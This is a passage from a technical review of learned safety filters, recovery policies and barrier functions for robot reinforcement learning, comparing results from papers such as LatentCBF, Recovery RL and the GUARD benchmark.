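Here a_safe is the cautious policy's action, ε is a small allowance for errors, and α sets how much safety the robot may give up in one step. With α = 0.9 and ε = 0, if the cautious action scores 0.8, any other action must score at least 0.72. The filter samples thousands of candidate actions, discards those that score too low, and executes the remaining one most like the proposal. If none passes, it executes the cautious action.

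The weakness is in the critic's training data, which the cautious policy normally generates by acting inside the world model. A cautious policy for the bag task may never grasp the bag, so the critic trains on many cautious actions but almost no lifts or drags, which are the actions the task policy proposes. Nakamura and colleagues observe that in ordinary reinforcement learning, a critic only has to be good enough to train a good policy. In a filter, its scores directly determine what the robot does.

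LatentCBF addresses this by training the critic on simulated episodes from both policies. Each episode starts from a recorded image and lasts eight steps. The task policy picks the actions in half of the episodes, and the cautious policy picks them in the other half. The method assumes that the task policy already exists and stays the same while the critic trains. This weakens the argument that engineers can build a safety layer once and reuse it with any later policy, because a policy that behaves differently may again propose actions that were rare in the critic's training data.

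LatentCBF also fixes a fault in the margin function, ℓ. When a network is trained only to separate safe images from failed ones, its output jumps abruptly between the two. The critic then scores nearly all actions as equally safe until just before failure, so the filter has little basis for choosing among them. Nakamura and colleagues add a gradient penalty, a training term that discourages steep changes in ℓ between safe and failed states. They prove that, for smooth and predictable dynamics, the upper bound on how steeply the safety value can change is proportional to the steepness of ℓ.

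The first test used a simulated car that steers past two round obstacles using camera images. Without a filter, the task policy avoided a collision in 41% of 100 runs. With the gradient penalty, LatentCBF avoided all collisions, and so did a simpler filter that switches to the cautious policy whenever a proposed action looks unsafe. When LatentCBF intervened, it changed the steering by 1.1 on average, 45% less than the switching filter's 2.0. Without the penalty, the switching filter avoided collisions in 97% of runs and changed the steering by 1.5 on average, so LatentCBF's changes were about 27% smaller than that version's.

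The hardware test shows the effect of the training data more directly. A robot arm held an open bag of sweets by its closed end and followed a fixed diagonal lift that always spilled them. LatentCBF removed the upward part of the motion and slid the bag along the table. A version trained without the task policy's data moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials. The number of trials was small, but the two versions differed only in their training data.

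Nakamura and colleagues then connected the filter to a task policy that had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations. They ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Bag not lifted | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to the cautious policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
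| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill but rescued almost none of the failed lifts. LatentCBF raised the success rate from 38% to 80%. This test didn't include the version trained without the task policy's data, so it can't show how much of the gain came from mixing in that data.

The remaining failures came from one starting position, where the arm failed to lift the bag in 60% of trials. From that position, the filter sometimes pushed the arm into situations that were missing from the task policy's training. Training a safety layer separately can therefore leave gaps in what the policy's training covers, as well as in the layer's own.

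### Obstacles in new places

A safety layer may also meet obstacles unlike those in its training data. Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, trained a barrier network for a simulated seven-joint robot arm. A planner moves the arm towards a target in small steps, ignoring obstacles, and the barrier network corrects any step that reduces safety too much. They trained three versions of the network, for increasingly varied obstacles. A plan succeeded if the arm came within 10 millimetres of its target without touching anything, according to a separate geometric check.

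With one fixed obstacle, the best setting succeeded in 75.6% of 500 runs. With four possible obstacle positions, success rose to 83.8%, perhaps because the variety led the network to learn a smoother function. When the obstacle's position, height and radius were all random, success fell to 33.0%, and most of the failures were collisions. The arm reached its target in 69.4% of these runs but stayed clear of the obstacle in only 39.8%. In random scenarios, the barrier did worse than the older method it was meant to replace, which adds a collision classifier to the planner's objective and had succeeded in 70.5% of them.

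Ravula and Ramesh give two reasons. The 15,000 recorded scenarios were too few for so many kinds of obstacle, and they came from a planner that ran without corrections. Once the barrier corrects a step, the planner continues from a different state and gradually moves away from the recorded paths. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. They didn't test how much each cause contributed.

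Ravula and Ramesh found that the corrected planner was often already in an unsafe state before the barrier acted. The average barrier value at that point was −0.28, where negative values mean unsafe. A barrier function is poorly suited to such states because it only requires the next value to be at least (1 − α) times the current one. With α = 0.05 and a current value of −0.28, the next value need only reach −0.266, so the arm may stay deep in the unsafe region for many steps. Ravula and Ramesh suggest collecting new data with the corrected planner and training again, but the layer would then no longer be trained just once, beforehand.

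In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tried to make one filter cover many constraints by letting the user name the obstacle in words, such as "avoid the milk box". In their tests, a simulated arm had to move a block or wipe a table among several objects, and the controller that proposed its actions did not use the instruction. The filter used camera images and a safety critic like the one in LatentCBF.

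One test of whether the filter recognised the right obstacle used scenes with two objects, one of them named as the obstacle. In the block task with familiar objects, the arm hit the named object in 26% of runs when the controller drove towards it. When the controller drove towards the other object, the filter correctly allowed contact in 74% of runs. With objects absent from the filter's training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the filter missed more dangers and also intervened more often without need. In the wiping task, the switch to unfamiliar objects raised contact with the named object from 38% to 56% and with the harmless one from 56% to 70%, which suggests that the filter intervened less overall.

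### Jitter and collisions between obstacles

Tabbara and colleagues also watched recordings of the failures, in which the arm often jittered in front of an obstacle without completing its task. The controller followed a fixed plan, so after each correction it proposed the same movement into the obstacle again. Better data about obstacles would not remove this problem, because the filter may be right to intervene every time and the controller cannot learn to go around the obstacle.

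When two forbidden objects stood close together, the filter often had trouble finding a safe action and could steer the arm away from one obstacle and into the other. The 2018 layer can fail similarly at corners, where it corrects for only one wall at a time. Random motion in a mostly open scene also produces few examples of tight gaps, where a correction for one obstacle is most likely to create a new danger.

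According to Tabbara and colleagues, the camera-based filter failed mostly because it could not judge depth, so poor data were probably not the main cause of these collisions. When the arm and an obstacle overlapped in the image, the filter could not determine whether they were touching. A version that received exact object positions reduced collisions in the wiping task from 72% to 48%. In the block task, the arm collided in 76% of runs without a filter and still collided in 46% with exact positions, the same rate as with the camera-based filter.

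### Errors at the edge of the safe set

Derajić (2026) explains in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a robot that moves continuously can leave the safe set only by crossing its boundary. A filter can be quite wrong deep inside the set without causing a collision, as long as it stops the robot from crossing the boundary.

A faster robot needs more room to brake, so the position of this edge depends on speed as well as distance. To learn where the edge lies, a network needs examples at many combinations of speed and distance, including the fast approaches that random data seldom contain.

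When Kushwaha and Biron's filter approves or corrects an action, its prediction satisfies the constraint by an amount they call the surplus. They prove that the barrier condition holds if and only if the model's error in the dangerous direction is no larger than the safety margin plus the surplus. The earlier example has no safety margin. At a signal of 0.5, the predicted value is 0.55, so the surplus is 0.35 and an error of 0.05 is harmless. At 0.85, the predicted value is exactly at the limit of 0.9, so the surplus is zero and the true value exceeds the limit by the full error.

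The same quality of model can therefore be good enough for one task and poor for another. On the quadrotors, at most 3% of steps had a surplus smaller than the margin. The margin covered 92% to 96% of the dangerous errors on those steps, and the barrier condition failed on at most 0.1% of all steps. Two simulated running robots had a speed limit and ran close to it on 69% and 99% of steps. Coverage was slightly better there, at 97% and 95%, but the condition failed on 1.9% and 4.8% of all steps. A policy rewarded for speed gets the most reward by running as close to the limit as the filter allows, so policy optimisation can move the robot into states where the filter's errors matter.

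Guarantees for learned filters depend on the worst error for the same reason. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) replaces an exact barrier with a neural network to save computing time. If the network's error never exceeds ε, the system is guaranteed to converge to a neighbourhood of the safe set, but not to stay inside the set. The size of that neighbourhood depends on ε. A low average error doesn't ensure even this weaker guarantee, because one large error near the edge of the set would break the bound.

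Some designs limit the damage from a bad prediction. Derajić computes the distance to the obstacle directly and trains the network only to predict how much to subtract for the robot's speed and limited braking. Since this amount can't be negative, no error in the network can make the inside of a known obstacle count as safe, but the network can still underestimate the braking distance. Most of the training examples come from reachability calculations, so designers can include fast approaches to obstacles without having the robot perform them. These calculations require the robot's equations of motion.

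A more accurate model reduces some failures at the edge but doesn't prevent others. Kushwaha and Biron replaced their learned model with the simulator's own physical model, whose one-step errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller. When they made the three-dimensional quadrotor 5% heavier, it still sank below its minimum altitude in every episode, because the extra weight used up half of the motors' spare thrust. When they made it 5% lighter and had it hover, the physical model reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 26% to 4%.

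## Safety modules trained beforehand on dangerous situations

If recorded data contain too few dangerous situations, designers can create more in a simulator or on a task where mistakes do little harm. The safety module learns there and later protects an agent in a different setting. How well it protects the agent depends on how closely the dangers in training resemble those the agent meets later.

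### An instinct carried from one task to another

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, paired the task policy with a second network, which they compared to an animal's inborn fear of predators. This instinct network receives the state and the proposed action a_P. It outputs an action of its own, a_I, and a number m between 0 and 1. The agent executes a blend of the two actions:

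a = m·a_P + (1 − m)·a_I

At m = 1 the policy's proposal passes unchanged, and at m = 0 the instinct network has full control. If the policy proposes 1.0 (full speed ahead) and the instinct network proposes −1.0, then at m = 0.25 the agent reverses at half speed.

To learn this, the instinct network needed a good supply of collisions. Grbic and Risi first trained a policy to reach a goal on an empty floor, so it learned to ignore everything except the goal. They then froze it and put 24 hazards on the floor, round zones that the agent can cross at a cost for every step inside. The frozen policy kept driving into them, and the instinct network learned to stop it. Its reward at each step was

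r = (1 − 100h) · m · p · 15,

where h is 1 inside a hazard and 0 outside, and p is the progress towards the goal. Outside the hazards, progress of 0.01 earns 0.15 at m = 1 and nothing at m = 0, which discourages needless interventions. Inside a hazard, the same progress at m = 1 earns −14.85. The formula has one odd consequence. A step inside a hazard that leads away from the goal earns a positive reward, because both (1 − 100h) and p are negative. The instinct network learned to avoid hazards all the same.

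Grbic and Risi then froze the instinct network and combined it with a randomly initialised policy on two other tasks. In Buttons, the agent has to press the correct one of four buttons among eight randomly placed hazards. In Push, it has to cross a field of 20 hazards and push a box to a target. They compared this combination with two policies that had no instinct network, one that learned from scratch and one that had already trained on the first task. Both of these policies lost points for entering hazards.

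On Buttons, the agent with the instinct network spent a median of 608 steps inside hazards per training run of about 64 million steps, or roughly one step in 100,000. Both baselines spent far more, though Grbic and Risi show their totals only in a plot. The policy with earlier training spent less time in hazards than the one that started from scratch, so some caution carried over even without an instinct network. On Push, the protected agent avoided hazards almost completely, while both baselines had many collisions early on. The protection slightly reduced reward on Buttons, where the agent moved more carefully, but made little difference to the typical reward on Push. These counts exclude collisions during the instinct network's own training, which took about as many steps as each later task.

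The hazards hardly changed between tasks. They were always stationary circles, and the agent detected them with the same dedicated distance sensors, though their arrangement and the goal were new. The policy was also new, so Grbic and Risi gave the instinct network the proposed action as an input. Their earlier version had not needed that input because its instinct network had developed together with the policy and adapted to its behaviour.

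In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) tried a simpler kind of transfer with a moving obstacle. Their agent practised in a harmless 10-by-10 grid, where a classifier learned to recognise states that led to a collision within two steps. In three new 15-by-15 grids, whenever the classifier flagged a state, a hand-written rule made the agent wait or step out of the obstacle's path. With Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, the share of training episodes that ended in a collision fell from 28.7% to 6.2%, from 14.8% to 3.2% and from 12.9% to 4.8%. The classifier used only the distance to the obstacle and the directions the agent and obstacle were moving, so the size of the grid didn't matter. But the obstacle moved up and down in every grid, and Entezami and colleagues warn that many real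 environments are too complex for designers to build a practice version with the same dynamics.

### Recognising danger without escaping it

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a separate recovery policy whose only job is to get the robot out of danger. A safety critic decides when it takes over. The critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation,

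Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·E[Q(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if state s violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen three steps from now gives 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. If the estimate for the proposed action exceeds a threshold, the robot executes the recovery policy's action instead.

Thananjeyan and colleagues collected the pre-training data for Recovery RL by steering robots into danger. In the navigation tasks, they started the robot in various places and drove it towards the nearest obstacle. In another task, a gripper had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours, so they guided the gripper to the block and added noise to its movements once it was close. Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method.

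Both the critic and the recovery policy kept learning alongside the task policy, but most of the benefit came from pre-training. In the block task, removing pre-training made results much worse, and removing the later updates did far less harm. A dataset of 1,000 steps was enough for good performance, while the main experiment used 20,000. A small dataset can therefore be enough if it contains the right failures, but Thananjeyan and colleagues tested this on only one task.

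In most tasks, the remaining violations happened after the recovery policy had taken control, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot failed to escape it. In the block task, the robot did much better when it planned its escape with a learned model of the dynamics than when a recovery network chose each action directly. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning made up for some of the critic's errors.

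### A backup policy that learns to dodge

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) focuses on escaping dangerous situations. Its experiments use a simulated robot arm in three scenes. In Space, a model space station and an asteroid orbit the arm on fixed paths. In Ball, balls fly at the arm from random directions. In Human, a person reaches for random points and ignores the robot. An arm that moved at random collided with something after about three seconds in each scene.

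The backup policy trained in two-second episodes and earned reward for keeping the arm's parts away from the obstacles, the table and each other. Kiemel and colleagues would not update the policy later, so they wanted it to practise from as many situations as possible. They placed the obstacles at random and drew random joint positions, speeds and accelerations within the arm's limits. Some episodes therefore began with the arm already moving fast towards an obstacle, a situation that random exploration seldom produces. Training raised the share of episodes without a collision from 38–51% to 91–94%. The share could not reach 100% because some of the random starts made a collision unavoidable.

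A background simulation determines when the backup policy takes over. Every 0.1 seconds, it runs the proposed action followed by N steps of the backup policy. The arm executes the proposed action if the simulation shows no collision, and otherwise executes the backup policy's action. That action is the next one in the escape found one step earlier, so the arm always has an escape ready when it executes a proposed action that looks risky.

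Kiemel and colleagues identify three ways this can fail. The arm may start in a state from which the backup policy can't escape. The simulation may stop too early, for example after two seconds when the escape leads to a collision in the third. Or the obstacles may move differently from the simulated ones, for example when the next ball comes from an unexpected direction.

To measure the effect of the last two causes, they chose only starting states with a safe escape of at least three seconds. They also ran versions of Ball and Human in which the simulation was given the obstacles' future movements. The table gives the average time until a collision, in seconds, for an arm whose task policy proposes random actions.

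| Simulated escape | Space | Ball | Ball, known throws | Human | Human, known movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 7 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.5 s | 170 | 64 | 69 | 63 | 701 |
| 2 s | over 2,000 | 160 | 165 | 72 | over 2,000 |
| 3 s | over 2,000 | 116 | 182 | 65 | over 2,000 |

In Human, unpredictability caused nearly all the collisions that remained with a two-second horizon. In Ball, simulating the actual future throws hardly helped at that horizon, so most of the remaining collisions happened because the simulation didn't look far enough ahead. An arm that has just dodged one ball may be badly placed for the next, and it has no safe place to wait. A longer horizon helped only when the simulation used the actual future. Otherwise, three seconds gave worse results than two, because a single simulated future becomes less informative the further it extends.

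Kiemel and colleagues also tried braking as the fallback. With this fallback, the arm collided after 14 to 32 seconds on average, always with a moving obstacle, because stopping doesn't get the arm out of the way.

### A learned estimate in place of the simulation

The background simulation was too slow for a real robot. On a desktop computer, checking just half a second of escape took longer than the movement itself. Kiemel and colleagues therefore trained a risk network to estimate the probability of a collision instead. In each of many training trials, they put the simulated arm in a random state, applied a random action, ran the backup policy for two seconds and recorded whether the arm collided. Computing the network's estimate took 9% to 19% of the available time. The network can also represent uncertainty, since it learns from many possible futures, but its errors are a new cause of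 collisions.

With the risk network in place, a new task policy learned to reach for targets. The trained arm went 423 to 1,647 seconds between collisions in Space, 69 to 89 in Ball and 96 to 191 in Human, depending on the type of risk network and the threshold for intervening. A stricter threshold made the arm safer but slower. In Ball, with one type of network, it raised the time between collisions from 69 to 89 seconds and lowered the rate of targets reached from 0.70 to 0.52 per second. Even stricter thresholds could hardly have improved on 89 seconds, because the arm went only 85 seconds between collisions when the backup policy controlled it alone.

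In Human, the backup policy intervened more often as the task policy learned. In the stricter setting, the share of actions it replaced rose from 7.5% at the start of training to about 16% at the end. Perhaps the task policy had learned to work closer to the person, where the targets were.

Kiemel and colleagues then reused the backup policies and risk networks, without updating them, for a task in which the arm drops balls into moving basketball hoops. The arm went more than 20,000 seconds between collisions in Space and Human, but 86 seconds in Ball. The time in Human was over 100 times as long as in the reaching task, so the level of safety that the same module provides can vary greatly with the task.

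They also compared their method with the projection-based layer of Pham and colleagues in a simplified version of Space. For an untrained task policy, their method increased the time until a collision from 36 to 855 seconds compared with the projection layer, and reduced the share of changed actions from 12.3% to 7.1%. The projection layer can face constraints that no action satisfies, whereas the backup policy always provides an action, though not necessarily a safe one.

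The risk network is easier to reuse than the critic in Recovery RL because its prediction does not depend on the task policy. It predicts whether the backup policy would escape after the proposed action. The critic in Recovery RL predicts violations under the agent's current behaviour, so its estimates can become outdated as the task policy learns.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a simulated vehicle in a city. Its critic estimates the safety of fixed manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction on the left. The estimate depends on the manoeuvre and the surroundings but not on the policy that chooses between manoeuvres, so data from any such policy can train the critic. On a map where the vehicle sometimes repeated its previous move instead of making the chosen one, a pre-trained critic led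 to 99% fewer violations than a Lagrangian method, while a critic that learned during policy optimisation led to 80% fewer. Pre-training took place on the same map as the test, which is the easiest case for transfer.

Kiemel and colleagues didn't test transfer between kinds of danger either. Each scene had its own backup policy, and they never tested the one from the Ball scene on avoiding a person. When they ran a reaching policy on a real arm, they assumed that the space station and the asteroid moved as they had in training.

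### Practising the escape in 2026

Recent methods still train the escape behavior separately. *SafeExplorer* (2026) starts simulated walking robots in extreme joint positions to imitate the failures a task policy will produce while learning. *DUGM-R* (2026) trains a recovery policy for a mobile robot after freezing both the navigation policy and the network that estimates risk. The recovery policy earns reward for lowering the estimated risk and for eventually completing the task, so that it doesn't escape to a place where the robot can't continue. Freezing the risk network gives the recovery policy a stable target, but any errors in the network's estimates affect what the policy learns.

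A real robot can damage itself while practising escapes. *SEVI* (2026) therefore learns recovery from recorded corrective actions. It hands control to the recovery policy when the safety critic predicts high risk or is uncertain about the proposed action. The second trigger offers some protection against dangers missing from the training data, provided the critic's uncertainty rises in those situations.

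### A critic trained on mixed behaviour

*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, by two master's students at Chalmers University of Technology (Chen and Nan, 2026), describes a safety layer for task policies that engineers can't retrain. Chen and Nan pre-trained the layer's critic on four kinds of behaviour: pursuing the task, acting at random, avoiding obstacles and deliberately seeking collisions. They used all four because a competent task policy alone would have visited too few dangerous states. Nakamura and colleagues had mixed data from two policies for a similar reason.

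The critic takes only a few local measurements as input, including the direction of the nearest obstacle and how fast the robot is approaching it. It outputs a collision risk between 0 and 1 and a second estimate that rises earlier, when the robot starts to get too close.

The layer first checks whether the robot is moving towards the nearest obstacle. If it isn't, the proposed action passes, however close the obstacle may be. If it is, the response depends on the estimated risk:

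- At low risk, the robot executes the proposal unchanged.
- At moderate risk, which in the mazes usually meant an estimate of 0.3 to 0.5, the layer samples 64 similar actions and refines the best four. It executes the winner only if this lowers the estimated collision risk by a minimum amount.
- At high risk and very close to an obstacle, a recovery network takes over. It adds a correction to the proposed action, usually pointing away from the obstacle.

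Chen and Nan tested the layer in simulation on two mazes and two robot-arm tasks:

| Task | Episodes with a collision, without layer | With layer | Task success, without layer | With layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 58.7% | 29.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Large maze | 65.3% | 41.3% | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| Arm reaching past obstacles | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Arm moving an object past a wall | 94.0% | 13.3% | 90.0% | 95.3% |

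Success rose in the wall task because the unprotected arm sometimes got stuck against the wall until time ran out. The 0% figure for the reaching task needs some caution. Chen and Nan count a clearance of 2 centimetres or less as a collision but report an average minimum clearance of only 1.3 centimetres with the layer. They don't explain this discrepancy. The results for each arm task also come from a single training run.

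Small corrections and recovery worked best together. In a separate test in the medium maze, 62% of episodes had a collision without the layer, 46% with small corrections alone, 42% with recovery alone and 31% with both. In the large maze, small corrections alone did better than recovery alone (46% against 51%), perhaps because the longer corridors left more time to correct the robot's course early. In the wall task, adding small corrections to recovery reduced the share of time steps in collision from 3.3% to 0.5%, and the number of recovery steps per episode from 12.6 to 10.8. The layer still triggered a correction or a recovery on about 27 of the 66 steps in an average episode.

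Chen and Nan's version of Recovery RL did much worse in the wall task. At the threshold used in training, the recovery policy prevented most collisions, but the arm never completed the task. At a looser threshold, the arm succeeded in 92% of episodes and collided in 97%. The recovery policy had either full control or none, and no threshold they tried gave both safety and success.

Chen and Nan also tested the layer against two new dangers. When they added a narrow wall to the large maze without retraining, the layer reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 70% to 44%, a 37% reduction and the same as in the original maze. The critic's measurements describe the nearest obstacle wherever it stands, so the new wall posed no special difficulty. When they pushed the robot towards danger for five steps, the layer reduced the share only from 78% to 66%, a 15% reduction, partly because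 it could not act during the push. They didn't test moving obstacles.

The critic and the recovery network keep learning while the layer is in use, although the task policy stays frozen. Chen and Nan point out that when an intervention succeeds, the new data show a risky state with no collision after it, so the critic may gradually learn that such states are safe. To keep collisions in the critic's training data, they draw 20% to 25% of each batch from the original mixed data.

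## Separate layers compared with safety trained into the policy

Most of the experiments so far compared a safety layer with no layer or with another layer. To compare separate layers with integrated training, researchers have to run both on the same tasks with the same learning algorithm, since a better algorithm can raise reward or lower cost by itself. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) did this for two separate layers and five integrated methods. It is a benchmark, a collection of simulated robots, tasks and dangers for testing methods under the same conditions.

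### Two families on one learning algorithm

Every method in GUARD builds on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy gradient algorithm that limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies at each update. KL divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. TRPO by itself does not account for cost and serves as the baseline.

The integrated methods change the update. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), from 2017, adds the cost limit to TRPO's problem:

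maximise E[A(s, a)] over new policies π, subject to

KL(π, πₖ) ≤ δ and C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d.

Here πₖ is the current policy, and the *advantage* A(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s minus the current policy's average return from that state. A_C is the same quantity for cost. The last condition limits the new policy's predicted cost, which is calculated before the update. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ is the same as multiplying by 100, so if the current cost is 5 and the limit is 4, the new actions must lower the cost by an average of at least 0.01 per step. The prediction is approximate, so the policy can still exceed the limit.

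A variant called PCPO takes a step towards higher reward and then projects the policy back onto the set of policies that meet the limit. It projects the whole policy once per update, whereas the 2018 layer projects single actions.

The other three integrated methods, the Lagrangian method, feasible actor-critic (FAC) and interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), use penalties. FAC replaces the Lagrangian method's single weight λ with a network that outputs a weight for each state, so it can penalise danger heavily near a hazard and lightly on open floor. IPO adds the term log(d − C(π))/t to the objective, where t is a constant, and this term falls towards minus infinity as the cost C(π) approaches d.

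The two separate layers, the linear layer of Dalal and colleagues and the unrolling safety layer, correct the proposed actions without changing the policy's update.

### Correcting an action in many small steps

Zhang and colleagues, who had found the linear layer ineffective on six tasks, proposed the unrolling layer in the same 2022 paper. It relies on a safety critic, Q_C(s, a), so it can take account of dangers many steps away. It also doesn't assume that the effect of an action is linear. Starting from the proposed action a₀, the layer repeats

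aₖ₊₁ = aₖ − (η / Zₖ) ∇ₐ[Q_C(s, aₖ) − d]⁺.

The bracket is the amount by which the estimated cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't, so the action stops changing once the estimate is within the limit. In the version in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), Zₖ is the largest absolute value among the gradient's entries, so each round moves the most influential entry of the action by exactly η.

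Suppose the action is a single number, the critic's estimate is 0.5a and the limit is 0.2. A proposal of 1.0 gives an estimate of 0.5, which is above the limit. With η = 0.05, the layer lowers the action to 0.95, then 0.90, and stops after 12 rounds at 0.4. GUARD allows 20 rounds of this size, so no entry of the action can move by more than 1.0, which is half of its range from −1 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues found that the extra rounds raised computing time to four to five times that of a plain policy, though a desktop computer could still produce 400 actions per second. Their original method also includes safety in the policy's training, whereas GUARD describes only the correction. In both versions the critic keeps learning from new data, so the unrolling layer is less separate from policy optimisation than the linear layer.

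### What the zero-cost target does

GUARD combines nine robots, four tasks and two kinds of danger into 72 test suites. The robots include a simple one called Point that moves on a flat floor, a four-legged one called Ant, arms with three and six joints, and a drone. The tasks are reaching goals, pushing a ball, chasing moving targets and defending an area. Each suite has either eight hazards that stay still or eight "ghosts" that drift towards the robot. Zhao and colleagues report results for 45 suites: all 36 with hazards and the nine goal tasks with ghosts. Each result averages only two random seeds, so small differences are unreliable.

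Both layers need data before they can correct anything. Zhao and colleagues collected theirs by running plain TRPO, without any protection, for the first third of training. This took about 2 million steps for the simpler robots and 10 million for the Ant. Because the policy was already learning to head for its goals, these data should contain more goal-directed movement toward hazards than the 2018 data, which came from random actions.

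Every safety method had a cost limit of zero. Cost is never negative, so it could not fall below this limit. The Lagrangian method lowers its weight λ only when the cost is below the limit, so here λ could only rise or stay the same, which favours low cost over reward. The limit suits IPO even less, because IPO uses a logarithm that is defined only when the cost is below the limit. This may explain why IPO earned so little reward on several robots.

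### Results on four robots

Each cell in the table gives reward and then cost, both per episode, at the end of training for the goal task with eight fixed hazards.

| Method | Point | Ant | Three-joint arm | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no safety | 26.2 / 7.5 | 59.4 / 8.0 | 19.9 / 23.9 | 19.6 / 1.7 |
| CPO | 25.9 / 3.2 | 60.2 / 8.1 | 16.3 / 22.1 | 18.4 / 1.0 |
| PCPO | 24.9 / 3.7 | 60.4 / 8.9 | 21.5 / 16.3 | 5.0 / 0.2 |
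| Lagrangian | 25.5 / 2.5 | 35.0 / 2.8 | 6.1 / 2.1 | 17.5 / 1.0 |
| FAC | 27.0 / 2.2 | 48.3 / 5.7 | 10.1 / 3.3 | 17.0 / 1.1 |
| IPO | 20.3 / 4.4 | 2.6 / 6.3 | 2.4 / 12.6 | 15.7 / 0.9 |
| Linear layer | 19.1 / 3.5 | 24.1 / 46.0 | 4.2 / 0.5 | 11.0 / 0.2 |
| Unrolling layer | 24.7 / 7.0 | 59.2 / 9.2 | 15.7 / 8.7 | 17.4 / 1.1 |

On Point, the Lagrangian method and FAC cut the cost by about two thirds and lost almost no reward. The linear layer halved the cost but lost more than a quarter of the reward, and the unrolling layer changed little.

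On the Ant, the linear layer had almost six times the cost of plain TRPO, which has no safety method, and earned less than half the reward. The Lagrangian method cut TRPO's cost by 65% but lost 41% of the reward. CPO and PCPO kept all of the reward, but their costs were no lower than TRPO's. Training safety into the policy therefore doesn't guarantee a safer robot, and the result depends heavily on which integrated method is used. No method reached zero cost on any of these four robots.

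### Why the linear layer fails on the Ant

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between robots to the linear approximation, which works well for the drone and the three-joint arm but is inaccurate for the Ant's highly nonlinear movement. The robots' mechanics make this plausible. A linear model suits the drone because each entry of its action adds force at one propeller, and these forces add up. It suits the arm because the base is fixed, so in any given posture a torque at one joint accelerates the arm in a predictable direction.

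The Ant has eight joints and can move its body only by pushing its feet against the ground. A torque at one knee may push the body forward if the other legs are holding it up, and do almost nothing if they aren't. The linear model adds up the eight effects as if each torque acted alone. When its sensitivities are wrong, the layer changes the torques in the wrong direction and may disrupt the robot's gait. A robot that stumbles into a hazard and can't walk out could then build up a large cost, which would explain why using the layer was worse than using no layer.

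The other robots in the goal task fit this explanation. With fixed hazards, the linear layer reduced the cost on all five robots without legs and raised it on all four with legs, by 22% on the hopper, 23% on the humanoid, 30% on the walker and 477% on the Ant. The number of joints also seems to matter, since the layer cut the cost by 98% on the three-joint arm but by only 6% on the six-joint arm.

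On the three-joint arm, the layer's reduction in cost fell from 98% to 70% when moving ghosts replaced the hazards. The linear model has no term for an obstacle's own movement, just as it had none for the spaceship's coasting. On the drone, the reduction fell only from 88% to 86%.

Even where the linear layer worked, it reduced reward by 44% on the drone and 79% on the arm. On the arm, the unrolling layer offered a better compromise, lowering cost by 64% and reward by 21%.

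### Two conflicting conclusions

Zhao and colleagues write in their overview of the results that safety layers can reduce cost better than CPO, PCPO and Lagrangian methods. A few pages later, they rank Lagrangian methods as the safest, followed by CPO and PCPO, with safety layers last.

The full tables mostly support the later ranking. The Lagrangian method ended with a lower cost than the linear layer in 37 of the 45 test suites. The eight exceptions were all five drone suites, two suites with the three-joint arm and one with the humanoid. The unrolling layer beat the Lagrangian method in only three suites, all with the drone. The claim that layers cut cost better is therefore true for the drone and sometimes for the arm, but not for the benchmark as a whole.

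The later ranking, which uses four suites with Point and the Ant, also has a weakness because it averages the two layers' results. The linear layer's cost of 46.0 on the Ant worsens the average for the whole family, although the unrolling layer's cost of 9.2 was close to the unprotected policy's 8.0.

Ranking methods by cost alone also overrates those that are safer but do the task much worse. When the Ant had to defend an area, plain TRPO got a reward of 66 at a cost of 46. The Lagrangian method reduced the cost to 1.6, but its reward was −191. The linear layer was in between, with a reward of −15 and a cost of 15.

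The unprotected warm-up adds to the cost incurred during training. On the three-joint arm, the linear layer ended with a lower cost than the Lagrangian method, but its average cost per step over all of training was twice as high (0.0115 against 0.0057). Plain TRPO averaged 0.0293, and a third of that is 0.0098, so the warm-up could account for most of the layer's total. A designer who already had suitable logs would avoid the warm-up's share of the cost.

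### Pushing a box past obstacles

On PointPush1, the box-pushing task on which the linear layer had done poorly, *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* also tested methods that train safety into the policy, with a cost limit of zero. CPO delivered the box in 77% of episodes but had an average cost of 5.0 per episode. One Lagrangian method never delivered the box and had a cost of 8.3, and another delivered it in 8% of episodes with a cost of 1.4. The paper notes that earlier work allowed a cost of 25, and that the stricter limit made Lagrangian training unstable.

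The paper's own method beat them all, with 84% success and no safety violations, and it keeps safety separate from the learned policy. The policy, trained on reward alone, only chooses a nearby place for the robot to go next. A trajectory optimiser, a program that searches for a smooth path, plans a route there that avoids the obstacles, and another module follows that route.

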